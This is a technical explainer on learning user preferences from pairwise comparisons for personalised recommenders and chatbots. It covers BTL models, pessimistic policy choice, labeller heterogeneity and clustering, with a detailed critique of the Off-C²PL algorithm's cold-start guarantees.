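Gaps in coverage do the most damage when a developer picks the option with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which this policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however many comparisons the developer collects, because an option that labellers rarely compared can score highest by chance. They then use a pessimistic rule that scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They see the same principle in the common RLHF practice of penalising a language model for straying far from its original behaviour.

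The constant γ in the bound is 1 / (2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L limits the size of the feature vectors. Because γ shrinks quickly as rewards grow, raising LB from 1 to 5 makes the first part of the error bound about 30 times as large. Lu and Negahban compare the difficulty to estimating how often a coin lands heads when it almost always does. For example, if Omar picks the short answer every time, it is hard to tell whether his weight on length is −5 or −50.

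Choosing a good option is easier than estimating the weights, and clear preferences make it easier still. With Chen and Tan's algorithm, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, at a rate that depends on how far the best option is ahead of the others. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for reward models that are neural networks instead of weighted sums. Their upper limit on the loss is generally proportional to the cube root of the squared reward error, but it approaches the squared error itself when labellers nearly always have a clear preference for the best answer. For a squared error of 0.01, this lowers the limit from 0.22 towards 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

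### Pooling clicks and comparisons across users

Omar's two features were given in advance. A recommender can instead learn features from the whole community by replacing φ with the shared factors q_i of matrix factorisation. The difference z between films i and j is then q_i − q_j.

Bayesian personalised ranking, which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, developed for clicks, purchases and viewings, works this way. Such records contain no dislikes. If a developer fills the blanks in the table with zeros and trains a model to reproduce it, a perfect fit predicts zero for every item the user has not yet seen, which are the items it is supposed to rank. Rendle and colleagues instead assume that a user prefers each item they have chosen to each item they have not. They maximise

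Σ log σ(θ_u·(q_i − q_j)) − λ‖Θ‖²

over all such triples of user u, chosen item i and unchosen item j, where Θ contains every user's weights and every item's factors. This is the same penalised likelihood as Omar's, except that the computer now adjusts the features too. The training procedure draws triples at random, because going through them user by user would repeat the same chosen item many times in a row and slow the learning.

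Maya has watched two of the five films in the earlier example, which gives six triples. None of them compares Die Hard with Forrest Gump, so the method discards the one preference her ratings revealed. It also treats The Matrix as a film she passed over, although she may never have heard of it. When a user chooses from an on-screen menu, by contrast, the service has a record of which alternatives were shown.

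Even so, the method ranked items well. Rendle and colleagues hid one item from each user's record and measured how often a model ranked it above items the user had not chosen. On a Netflix sample with the star ratings removed, no single ranking for everybody could have scored above about 0.88. A simple neighbour method comfortably beat that limit, and Bayesian personalised ranking scored higher still. These users were not new, as each had at least ten films on record and the average was 57. For new users, the researchers suggest folding-in.

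Lu and Negahban, and Park and colleagues, asked how many explicit comparisons are needed from the whole community of users. Both teams assume a table of hidden scores, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and apply the BTL model to differences between scores in the same row. They assume the table has low rank r, meaning every row is a mixture of r basic taste profiles. Searching directly for a low-rank table is computationally intractable, so they limit or penalise the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which favours tables with few profiles.

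Lu and Negahban prove that the error in the table is of order √(r d log d / n), where n is the total number of comparisons and d is the average of the number of users and the number of items. Numerical ratings give the same order of error, even though each comparison gives only the sign of a difference. Park and colleagues found the same on MovieLens, where an algorithm that used the size of each rating difference predicted preferences no better than theirs, which used only the direction.

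For U users, K items and r taste profiles, Park and colleagues show that about r(1 + K/U) comparisons per user are necessary, and that this number times the square of a logarithm is sufficient. Learning each user's preferences separately would take about rK log K comparisons per user. With 10 taste profiles, 100,000 users and 10,000 items, and ignoring constants, 11 comparisons per user are necessary and about 1,500 are sufficient, compared with about 900,000 without pooling data across users. The guarantee is for average error when all users supply similar amounts of data, so it does not cover a single new user with three comparisons.

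The researchers' own experiment shows how large the minimum can be. They kept N ratings per user, converted them into comparisons, and scored the top ten items of each predicted ranking, where a score of 1 means a perfect order.

| Ratings per user | MovieLens (1 million), one ranking for all | MovieLens, personal rankings | Netflix, one ranking for all | Netflix, personal rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
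| 20 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.761 | 0.713 |
| 50 | 0.750 | 0.771 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| 100 | 0.748 | 0.790 | 0.766 | 0.801 |

When each person had given 20 ratings, one shared ranking served people better than personalized rankings. This is a harder case than a newcomer joining an established service, because nobody had a long rating history and the algorithm had to learn the factors themselves from sparse data.

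### When choices do not fit the model

Under the BTL model, the log-odds of a choice, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between two rewards. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each choice has log-odds of about 1. The log-odds of A over C must then be about 2, which means people prefer A to C about 88% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that rewards can reproduce a set of choices exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

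If people choose A over C only 73% of the time, no rewards fit all three percentages, but the ranking A, B, C still holds. If they choose C over A 73% of the time, their preferences form a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the model fitted to this cycle assigns all three options the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) separate the log-odds into a part that rewards can explain and a cyclic part. A poor fit is a milder failure than a cycle, which appears only when the cyclic part dominates.

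When people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the ranking can depend on which pairs they compare. The model fits the choices perfectly with the ranking A, B, C if nobody compares A with C, and with the ranking B, C, A if nobody compares A with B. Even when choices follow the model, the compared pairs must link all the options, directly or through other options. Otherwise, the data are not enough to rank one group of options relative to another. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), much of the modern theory assumes that the compared pairs form a random network. A log of what a recommender displayed is unlikely to resemble one.

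It is unclear how often individual people have cyclic preferences about chatbot answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an overall rate of 10.8% with one small Llama 3 model as the judge, which may not carry over to humans. Pooling different people's choices can also create cycles that none of them holds. If three labellers rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used a model that allowed for several orderings and recovered coherent ones from choices that looked cyclic when combined, although those choices also came from a language model.

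Several models relax the formula. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which replaces the difference between two rewards with a score for the pair. The score changes sign when the answers swap places, so the model can represent cyclic preferences. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) keeps the rewards but learns the curve that links them to probabilities, requiring only that the curve never slope downwards. Luo and colleagues' theory also covers older variants that let a labeller declare a tie.

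Even with these repairs, the fitted reward may not reflect what people want. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives the example of labellers who pick the more concise answer out of habit. Their choices pass the loop test, and the model learns to reward brevity because of that habit.

### Careless labellers and contrary ones

The basic model also assumes that everyone is equally consistent. A common correction gives each labeller u a consistency γ_u and sets the probability of choosing i over j to σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)), where the scores s are the same for everyone. A labeller with γ_u = 0 chooses at random, and the fitted model gives more weight to consistent labellers. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several corrections, including this one.

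This works if labellers share the same taste and differ only in how careful they are. If their tastes differ, someone who reliably prefers what most people reject looks careless or perverse, and the correction reduces their influence or reverses their votes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) covers models in which a negative value of this parameter marks a labeller who systematically reverses the labels. Changing the sign of every reward and every labeller's parameter leaves all the probabilities the same, so the choices alone are not enough to tell which labellers are honest. The developer has to make an assumption, such as that most labellers are honest.

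Giving each person their own θ_u allows for different tastes, but consistency can no longer be measured separately, because only the product γ_u θ_u affects the choices. A careful labeller and a hasty one with the same priorities will have vectors that point the same way but differ in length. Methods that group users by the distance between their vectors may therefore separate two people who would be happy with the same answers.

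### One model for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In standard RLHF, examples include the labeller's identity and the instructions they were following.

They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each option any score, the fitted BTL rewards rank options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another option. Suppose that 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

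| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies this as a known weakness of Borda voting. B leads because of its comparisons with C, which nobody ranks first. Without C in the dataset, A would win.

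Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this averaging gives labellers an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely report the order A, C, B, the average for B falls to 40% and A comes first.

A Borda ranking can also neglect a minority with much at stake. The researchers imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grants lowers the reward by 1 for each of the 80% of users who are well off and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. Mentioning them raises the average reward by 1.2, but four comparisons in five favour leaving them out, so the reward model learns to favour that too.

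The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average reward when disagreement is spread in the same way over every option. But the researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are, because each comparison shows which answer a person preferred but not by how much. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring the strength of each preference by recording how long the labeller took to choose. With these times and a model of how people reach decisions, its method can estimate the average reward without knowing who the labellers are.

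As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a variance s², and the probability of preferring a to b is Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer. The researchers tried the method on an Anthropic dataset in which labellers had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture although it was given no information about it.

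They also tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. Another version of the distributional model, which scored each answer near the bottom of its range, did so in 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, and the result may not hold for differences in taste. Cautious scoring also can't replace personalisation, because when labellers disagree about an answer's length, a wide range of rewards shows the disagreement but not which length the next user wants.

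To find that out, a developer has to record who made each comparison from the start. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that many comparisons from one known person would reveal that person's rewards, up to a constant, but that there is no way to sort users into groups with similar tastes when they are anonymous and may have contributed only one comparison each.

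## Grouping similar users and pooling their comparisons

A developer who knows who made each comparison can look for earlier labellers whose choices resemble a newcomer's, then fit a single estimate of preferences to their comparisons and the newcomer's. Pooling makes the estimate less subject to chance because it uses more comparisons, but it also pulls the estimate towards those labellers' tastes, which are rarely identical to the newcomer's.

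Suppose a new user prefers option A to option B with probability 0.7 and has answered ten times. Their neighbours prefer A with probability 0.6 and have answered 200 times in total. The developer knows neither probability and wants to estimate the new user's. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance, which comes from chance, plus the square of its bias, which is how far off the estimate is on average.

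The new user's own answers give an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10, so the mean squared error is 0.021. The pooled estimate has an expected value of (10 × 0.7 + 200 × 0.6) / 210, or 0.605, so its bias is about −0.095. Its variance is (10 × 0.21 + 200 × 0.24) / 210², or 0.0011. Adding the squared bias of 0.0091 gives a mean squared error of about 0.010, which is half the error without pooling.

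| New user's answers | Error, own answers only | Error, pooled with 200 neighbours' answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0102 |
| 23 | 0.00913 | 0.00911 |
| 24 | 0.00875 | 0.00903 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0052 |

Once the new user has given 24 answers, using only their own data is more accurate than pooling. If the neighbours' probability were 0.65 instead of 0.6, pooling would stay more accurate up to 136 answers. Collecting more data from the same neighbours hardly helps because the error is almost all bias. Even 2,000 of their answers would only lower it from 0.0102 to 0.0100.

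A weighted average would do better than either estimate. Giving the neighbours' average a weight of 65% and the new user's own average 35% lowers the error to 0.0073. But the best weight depends on how far apart the two probabilities are, and the developer has only ten answers to estimate that from.

### Grouping users while serving them

The grouping method in this section comes from research on bandits, which are problems in which a system repeatedly picks an option, observes only that option's payoff, and must balance trying unfamiliar options against repeating good ones. In *Online Clustering of Bandits*, Gentile, Li and Zappella (2014) assumed that a service's users fall into a few groups and that everyone in a group has the same preference vector. The service is not given the groups or their number.

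Their algorithm, CLUB, starts with a graph that links every user to every other user. It estimates each user's preference vector from that user's own payoffs by ridge regression. After serving user i, it deletes the link to user j if their two estimates are further apart than r_i + r_j, where

r_i = α₂ √( (1 + log(1 + T_i)) / (1 + T_i) )

T_i is the number of times the service has served user i, and α₂ is a constant that the developer tunes. The radius r_i, an allowance for error, starts at α₂ and falls to 0.56α₂ after ten rounds and 0.24α₂ after a hundred. Users who are still connected, directly or through others, form a group. CLUB makes recommendations from the group's pooled data, adding a bonus for options with little data.

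A newcomer therefore starts with the population's recommendations and moves into a smaller group as evidence accumulates. One weakness is that a user the service has not yet served may stay linked to members of two different groups, which prevents those groups from being separated. Gentile and colleagues assume that users arrive at random with equal probability, so nobody goes unserved for long.

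Grouping users lowers the limit on total lost reward. If the service knew the groups in advance and they were equal in size, this limit would grow in proportion to √(mT), where m is the number of groups and T the number of rounds. For 1,000 users in ten groups, that is a tenth of the limit for treating every user separately. CLUB has to discover the groups, but its limit still depends on the number of groups and the distances between them rather than on the number of users.

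One fixed set of groups may be too crude, because two people can agree about comedies but disagree about news. *Collaborative Filtering Bandits* (Li, Karatzoglou and Gentile, 2015) lets the grouping of users depend on the items under consideration, and also groups items that divide the users in similar ways. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces numerical payoffs with comparisons. Its system shows a user two options, learns which one the user prefers, and assumes that the choices follow the BTL model.

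All three methods keep collecting data, so a newcomer who starts in the wrong group can still leave it. A developer who has only a stored file of comparisons can't collect more data to correct a wrong grouping. *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts clustering to stored data with numerical payoffs, using one algorithm for limited data and another for plentiful data. The method still assumes that each user's records cover every direction of preference. Comparisons often don't, for example when every pair differs in length but none differs in formality.

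### Linking users by their stored comparisons

Liu and colleagues dropped this assumption in Off-C²PL, the algorithm behind their shared set-up for recommenders and labellers. It first estimates a preference vector θ̂_u for each user from that user's own comparisons, using the penalised likelihood described earlier. It also computes an information matrix for each user:

M_u = (λ/κ)I + Σ z_i z_iᵀ

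Here κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in reward. Liu and colleagues limit preference vectors and feature vectors to a length of 1, so two rewards differ by at most 2 and κ is 1 / (2 + e² + e⁻²), or about 0.105.

The next step gives each estimate a confidence radius:

r_u = ( √(λκ) + 2√( d log(1 + 4κN_u/(λd)) + 2 log(2U/δ) ) ) / ( κ √λ_min(M_u) )

In this formula, d is the number of features, N_u is the number of comparisons from user u, U is the number of users, and λ_min(M_u) is the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. With probability at least 1 − δ, every user's true vector lies within r_u of its estimate. CLUB's radius shrinks with every interaction, but r_u shrinks only when new comparisons test the least-tested direction.

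Off-C²PL starts with no links at all. It connects users u and v only if

‖θ̂_u − θ̂_v‖ < γ̂ − α(r_u + r_v)

where γ̂ is a threshold and α is at least 1. With α = 1, this means that the estimated distance plus both radii must be below the threshold. In other words, the algorithm links two people only if their true preferences would be close enough even in the worst plausible case. CLUB treats people as alike until the data show a difference, whereas Off-C²PL treats them as different until the data show that they are alike.

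The algorithm then pools the user's comparisons with those of their direct neighbours and fits a new estimate. If Omar is linked to a second labeller and she is linked to a third, Omar's estimate uses her data but not the third labeller's. This prevents a chain of small differences from joining people with very different tastes. Every comparison in the pool has equal weight, so a neighbour with 1,000 comparisons can outweigh a newcomer with ten.

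Since each user has their own set of neighbours, a service with 1,000 users may end up with 1,000 different policies. *Toward Deployable Personalization in Robotics* describes such policies as hard to validate and scale. Its method, PREC, instead learns a small set of representative reward models from many people's labels of good and bad behaviour.

### Choosing a policy pessimistically

A policy is a rule for choosing a response to each prompt. Like Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic rule, Off-C²PL picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, which is the estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty:

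θ̃·v − β √( vᵀ M̃⁻¹ v )

Here θ̃ is the pooled estimate and M̃ is the pooled information matrix. The vector v is the policy's average features minus those of a fixed reference, and β scales the penalty. The penalty is large when v points in a direction that the comparisons barely cover.

Suppose that Omar and his neighbours have compared 400 pairs that differ only in length and four that differ only in formality. The pooled estimate is (−0.5, 0.6), the reference is a long, casual answer, and β is 1. Ignoring the small contribution of λ, the diagonal entries of M̃ are 400 and 4. The chatbot has to choose between two answers:

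| Answer | Estimated reward relative to the reference | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, casual | 0.50 | 1/√400 = 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Long, formal | 0.60 | 1/√4 = 0.50 | 0.10 |

The formal answer has the higher estimate, but that estimate comes from only four comparisons, so the pessimistic rule chooses the short answer. With Omar's true weights of −1 and 0.5, this is the right choice. Trusting estimates too much also causes problems in practice. Zhu and colleagues mention that as developers train a language model harder against a learned reward, the true reward first rises and then falls.

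The reference affects the penalty, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a simplification that doesn't affect the chosen policy. If the reference in this example were the long, formal answer, that answer would have no penalty and a value of 0. The short, casual answer would score −0.60, which would reverse the choice. Liu and colleagues suggest using a representative reference, such as the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

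Another limitation is that the penalty accounts only for sampling noise. Comparisons from a neighbour with different tastes increase M̃ as much as comparisons from a true match, so they reduce the penalty even though they bias the estimate.

Finding the best policy exactly requires searching through every possible policy, which is practical only when there are few prompts and responses. For larger problems, Liu and colleagues suggest approximating the best policy with a standard reinforcement learning method.

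### Noise and bias in the guarantee

The main theorem limits the suboptimality gap, meaning the reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the user's best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most

√d (1 + γ̂√N_W) / √λ_min(M̃)

where N_W is the number of comparisons from neighbours whose true preference vectors differ from the user's. The 1 in the brackets stands for noise and γ̂√N_W for bias. Raising the threshold γ̂ adds neighbours, which can increase λ_min(M̃) and so lower the limit, but it can also increase the bias.

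If the comparisons cover all directions reasonably evenly, the limit is proportional to

1/√N + γ̂√η

where N is the number of pooled comparisons and η is the share that comes from mismatched neighbours. With 1,000 comparisons, a threshold of 0.3 and a tenth of the data from mismatched neighbours, the noise term is 0.03 and the bias term is 0.09. With 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions, noise falls to 0.01 and bias stays at 0.09. The opening example has the same pattern, with an error that levels off however many answers the neighbours supply.

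Uneven coverage makes pooling less useful. A neighbour's 1,000 length-only comparisons raise the smallest eigenvalue no more than 1,000 from Omar would. If the neighbour's tastes differ slightly from Omar's, those comparisons also increase N_W by 1,000 and make the limit worse. A more detailed version of the theorem depends on coverage only in the directions where a good policy differs from the reference, so gaps in other directions do no harm.

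The bias term disappears when γ̂ is no larger than γ, the smallest distance between two users from different groups. This works well if group members have identical preferences, but real people seldom do. When they don't, Liu and colleagues suggest treating each person as a separate group. Then γ is the smallest distance between any two people, and setting γ̂ that low would rule out all pooling. A higher γ̂ allows pooling with similar people, but their comparisons all count towards the bias term.

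### Setting the threshold

A developer won't normally know γ, so Liu and colleagues offer two rules for setting γ̂ from the data. Both start by finding the users who are demonstrably different from the test user, meaning that their estimated distance from the test user is greater than α times the sum of the two radii. The underestimating rule then sets γ̂ to the smallest lower limit on the distance to any of these users, while the overestimating rule uses the smallest upper limit.

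This invented example compares Omar with four other labellers, with α = 1:

| Labeller | Estimated distance from Omar | Combined radii | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bea | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Carl | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Dina | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Eli | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Dina and Eli are demonstrably different from Omar. The underestimating rule sets γ̂ to 0.30. Only Bea's upper limit is below that, so Bea is Omar's only neighbour. The overestimating rule sets γ̂ to 0.70 and adds Carl, who may or may not share Omar's tastes. Neither rule can make Dina or Eli Omar's neighbour, because γ̂ never exceeds the upper limit of a labeller who is demonstrably different.

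Liu and colleagues recommend the underestimating rule when bias is the greater danger, for example with labellers from different regions or in health care and education. They recommend the overestimating rule when noise is the main problem, as with sparse viewing histories or many features. If no user can be shown to differ from the test user, both rules set γ̂ to zero and the algorithm links nobody. This is likely for a newcomer with very few comparisons, because wide radii make differences hard to show.

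### Tests on simulated users and Reddit labellers

The researchers tested Off-C²PL on 40 simulated users in eight groups. Users in the same group had similar but not identical 768-entry preference vectors, and each user made 1,000 comparisons. They also tested it on real choices between pairs of summaries from Reddit TL;DR. The 76 labellers in that dataset had each judged from two to more than 18,000 items. The researchers kept the 42 who had judged more than 1,000 and sampled 1,000 comparisons from each.

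The experiment gave each of 40 users between 100 and 1,000 comparisons and averaged the results over 20 runs. The baselines included two standard clustering methods, k-means and DBSCAN. Three others applied Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method to the test user's own data, to all users' data, or to the data of the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The table shows Off-C²PL's reported improvement over each baseline.

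| Baseline | Simulated users | Reddit labellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-means groups | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| DBSCAN groups | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Everybody's data | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| Own data only | 3.4% | 86.2% |

If these percentages are reductions in the suboptimality gap, the gap for simulated users was about eight times as large with k-means as with each user's own data, so poor grouping was much worse than no grouping. Off-C²PL had a clear advantage over using each user's own data when users had few comparisons, but most of that advantage disappeared once they had more than 800. On Reddit, using everybody's data was slightly better than using each labeller's own. This suggests that the labellers agreed with one another more than the simulated groups did, which is plausible for people judging the same kind of summaries.

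With about 400 comparisons per labeller, Off-C²PL's gap on Reddit was close to zero. The researchers measured this gap against a reference policy fitted to the full dataset by maximum likelihood, because nobody knows a real labeller's best policy. The gap therefore measures how well an algorithm with some of the data reproduces the policy that a similar model learns from all of it. If a weighted sum of features describes the labellers badly, both policies can be wrong in the same way, and the gap will be small even if the summaries are far from the best ones for the labellers. Testing how often each method predicts held-out choices would have avoided this problem.

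The paper also leaves unclear whether each labeller had a separate reference policy. A single policy fitted to all labellers would favour methods that pool data.

Two further experiments varied the number of features and the threshold. With more features, the gap widened for simulated users, though more slowly for Off-C²PL than for the other methods. On Reddit, cutting the features from 768 to 100 made no noticeable difference. The paper's description of the threshold experiment contradicts its definition of γ̂. According to the paper, "overly small values merge unrelated users" and overly large ones prevent pooling within true groups. But under the connection rule, a larger threshold links more people. Either the description is reversed or the experiment used a different parameter.

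*Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*, a 2026 version of the paper by Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, reports gains of at least 57.5% over the baselines on simulated and real data. In the 2025 version, 57.5% was the smallest gain on Reddit, and it came from an extension that asks the test user extra questions. The smallest gain on simulated data in that version was 3.4%, over using each user's own data alone.

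### Whether a new user can have neighbours

Liu and colleagues' experiments included no cold-start users, despite the cold-start framing. Every user had at least 100 comparisons, and the researchers varied the number for all users together. In a typical cold start, one person has very little data and many others have plenty. The researchers excluded 34 labellers from the Reddit test, including those closest to that situation, such as anyone who had judged only two items.

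The radius formula shows what would happen to such a person. With no comparisons, the information matrix contains only the penalty, and the formula reduces to

r_u = 1 + 2√( 2 log(2U/δ) / (κλ) )

For a user with no comparisons, the radius is greater than 1 whatever the settings. A radius of 1 already includes every possible preference, because the user's estimate is zero and a preference vector has a maximum length of 1. With 40 users, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, the radius is about 25. A larger λ would reduce it, but the theorem restricts λ, and the radius is never below 7.2 under those restrictions. Two true preference vectors are at most 2 apart, so any threshold above 2 treats all users as potential matches. A user with no comparisons therefore has no neighbours at any useful threshold.

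A few comparisons don't solve the problem. The next table uses the same settings with 768 features, as in the experiments. The last row assumes the best possible coverage, where the differences all have the maximum length and are spread evenly over all directions.

| Comparisons by the user | Confidence radius |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 100 | 47 |
| 400 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 94 |

The radius grows at first because fewer than 768 comparisons always leave some direction untested, so the smallest eigenvalue stays the same while the logarithm in the numerator grows with the number of comparisons. For two users with 1,000 comparisons each, the radii add up to about 187, so the connection rule can't hold at any threshold up to 2. Raising λ to about 29, the most the theorem allows here, still leaves each radius at about 7. With λ = 1, each user would need about 690 million perfectly spread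 comparisons for the two radii to add up to 2.

Having fewer features shrinks the radius, but not enough for a newcomer. With 100 features and 1,000 comparisons, the radius is at least 37. With two features, as in Omar's example, it is 2.2 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.76 after 10,000.

The automatic rules for setting the threshold don't help either. With λ = 1 and 1,000 comparisons, the penalty limits the length of every estimate to about 37, so two estimates are never more than 75 apart, which is less than their combined radii of 187. No two users can be shown to differ, so both rules set γ̂ to zero.

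The simulated data don't quite match the theorem's assumptions. Liu and colleagues drew the feature differences from a standard normal distribution, which in 768 dimensions produces vectors about 28 long, while the theorem assumes a length of at most 2. Comparisons with longer vectors carry more information, but the same formula still gives a radius of about 72 after 1,000 of them.

If the algorithm had linked nobody in the Reddit experiment, it would have used only the test labeller's own data and matched the baseline that does the same. It reportedly did 86.2% better, so the researchers probably used settings outside the range the theorem covers. The paper gives no values for λ, δ, α or γ̂ in its experiments. The researchers may have scaled down the radii, much as Gentile and colleagues did in CLUB, where they described the radii as simplified versions of the theoretical ones with adjustable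 factors. Or they may have used a threshold far above 2. When everyone has the same number of comparisons and similar coverage, the radii are nearly equal, so a threshold of about 190 would work as an ordinary cut-off on the distance between estimates.

Confidence limits like these are often much wider than the actual errors, so grouping may still work well with a tuned cut-off. The Reddit results give some support for this, but only for labellers who have made hundreds of comparisons. They don't support the claim that the guarantee explains the gains, and they don't show how a tuned version would handle someone with three comparisons.

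For a user with no comparisons, the algorithm's recommendation doesn't depend on other users' preferences. The user's estimate is zero, so all policies have the same estimated reward and differ only in their penalty. The algorithm therefore chooses the policy whose average features are closest to the reference. If the reference is the most common feature vector in the data, the newcomer gets the most typical kind of response, even if most labellers disliked it. CLUB avoids this by starting with a complete graph, so a newcomer's first recommendations are based on other users' preferences.

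## What can be assumed before a new user's first answer

Before a new user has answered anything, a system's choices depend entirely on its prior, the probability distribution it starts with over that person's preferences. All the methods described so far have a prior, even where nobody chose it deliberately. The usual penalty on large weights amounts to a normal distribution centred on zero. For film ratings, this sensibly treats the new user as average, but for pairwise comparisons it treats them as indifferent between all answers, so the system predicts a 50% chance that they prefer a clear explanation to a muddled one.

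Developers can get a better prior from earlier users' choices, background facts about the new user, or a language model's general knowledge of how people choose. If earlier users have faced the same kind of choice, their choices are usually the best source, and a few dozen users are often enough.

### Starting from the population

A hierarchical Bayes model treats each person's preference vector as a draw from a population:

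θ_u ~ N(μ + Δf_u, Σ)

Here μ is the population's average preference vector, and f_u lists background facts about user u, such as their age or whether they own a car, measured relative to the average person. Δ is a table of how much each fact shifts each preference. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much people with the same facts still differ, and which of their preferences vary together. The model estimates μ, Δ and Σ jointly from earlier users' choices. Its starting estimate for a new user with no recorded facts is μ.

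The model also determines how much weight to give a person's own data, because Σ estimates how much people usually differ. The new user's ten answers in the earlier pooling example could not provide that estimate.

Suppose that a chatbot developer's earlier labellers have average weights of −0.5 on length and 0.2 on formality. Each weight has a variance of 1 across people, and the covariance between them is 0.6, so people who like longer answers than most also tend to like more formal ones. After one choice, with z the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, the most probable vector satisfies

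θ = μ + (1 − σ(θ·z)) Σz

This is the earlier equation for Omar's estimate, with μ in place of zero and Σ in place of 1/λ. When Omar picks a short, casual answer over a long, casual one, z is (−1, 0) and Σz is (−1, −0.6). The −0.6 changes his formality weight, even though the two answers were equally casual.

| Omar's choices so far | Length weight | Formality weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.50 | 0.20 |
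| Short over long | −0.81 | 0.02 |
| Short over long, then formal over casual | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| Long over short instead | 0.00 | 0.50 |

With a covariance of zero, Omar's first choice would have left the formality estimate at 0.20. Omar is an exception to the population's pattern, with true weights of −1 for length and 0.5 for formality, so his first answer moves the formality estimate the wrong way. His second answer corrects it but moves the length estimate back up. The covariance would help for most people in this population.

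A normal distribution also has only one peak. If half the labellers want short responses and half want long ones, its mean matches neither group, though its large variance lets a new user's first few answers move the estimate quickly.

### Asking a language model for trade-offs

A population prior requires earlier users who resemble the newcomer and faced a comparable choice, and a new product or service has no such users. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tried using a language model instead. They gave it a description of the choice and, optionally, a short profile of the user, and asked what trade-offs the user would make.

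One of the tests used a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground train in Switzerland. A typical prompt describes a woman aged 39 to 54 who earns 50,000 to 100,000 francs a year, commutes in second class without luggage and pays her own fare. The model has to give the number of francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay to take an ordinary train, or a car, instead of Swissmetro if the time and cost were the same.

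The researchers asked the language model for sums of money because preference weights have no natural units. A language model has nothing to compare a weight of −0.75 with, but people do write about how much money an hour is worth to them.

The conversion from francs to weights is simple arithmetic. Suppose the model estimates the value of an hour at 30 francs, or 0.5 francs a minute. The method fixes the weight on cost at −1 per standard deviation of cost in the survey. If the standard deviations of cost and time are 50 francs and 75 minutes (invented figures), 75 minutes are worth 37.5 francs, so the weight on time is −37.5/50, or −0.75. A trip that costs 50 francs more and takes 75 minutes less then has a reward 0.25 lower than the alternative's, and the logistic function gives a 44% chance that the woman chooses it. For three or more options, the researchers used the multinomial logit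 model, which extends the BTL model. The probability of choosing option j is exp(θ·x_j) divided by the sum of that expression over all options, where x_j holds option j's attributes.

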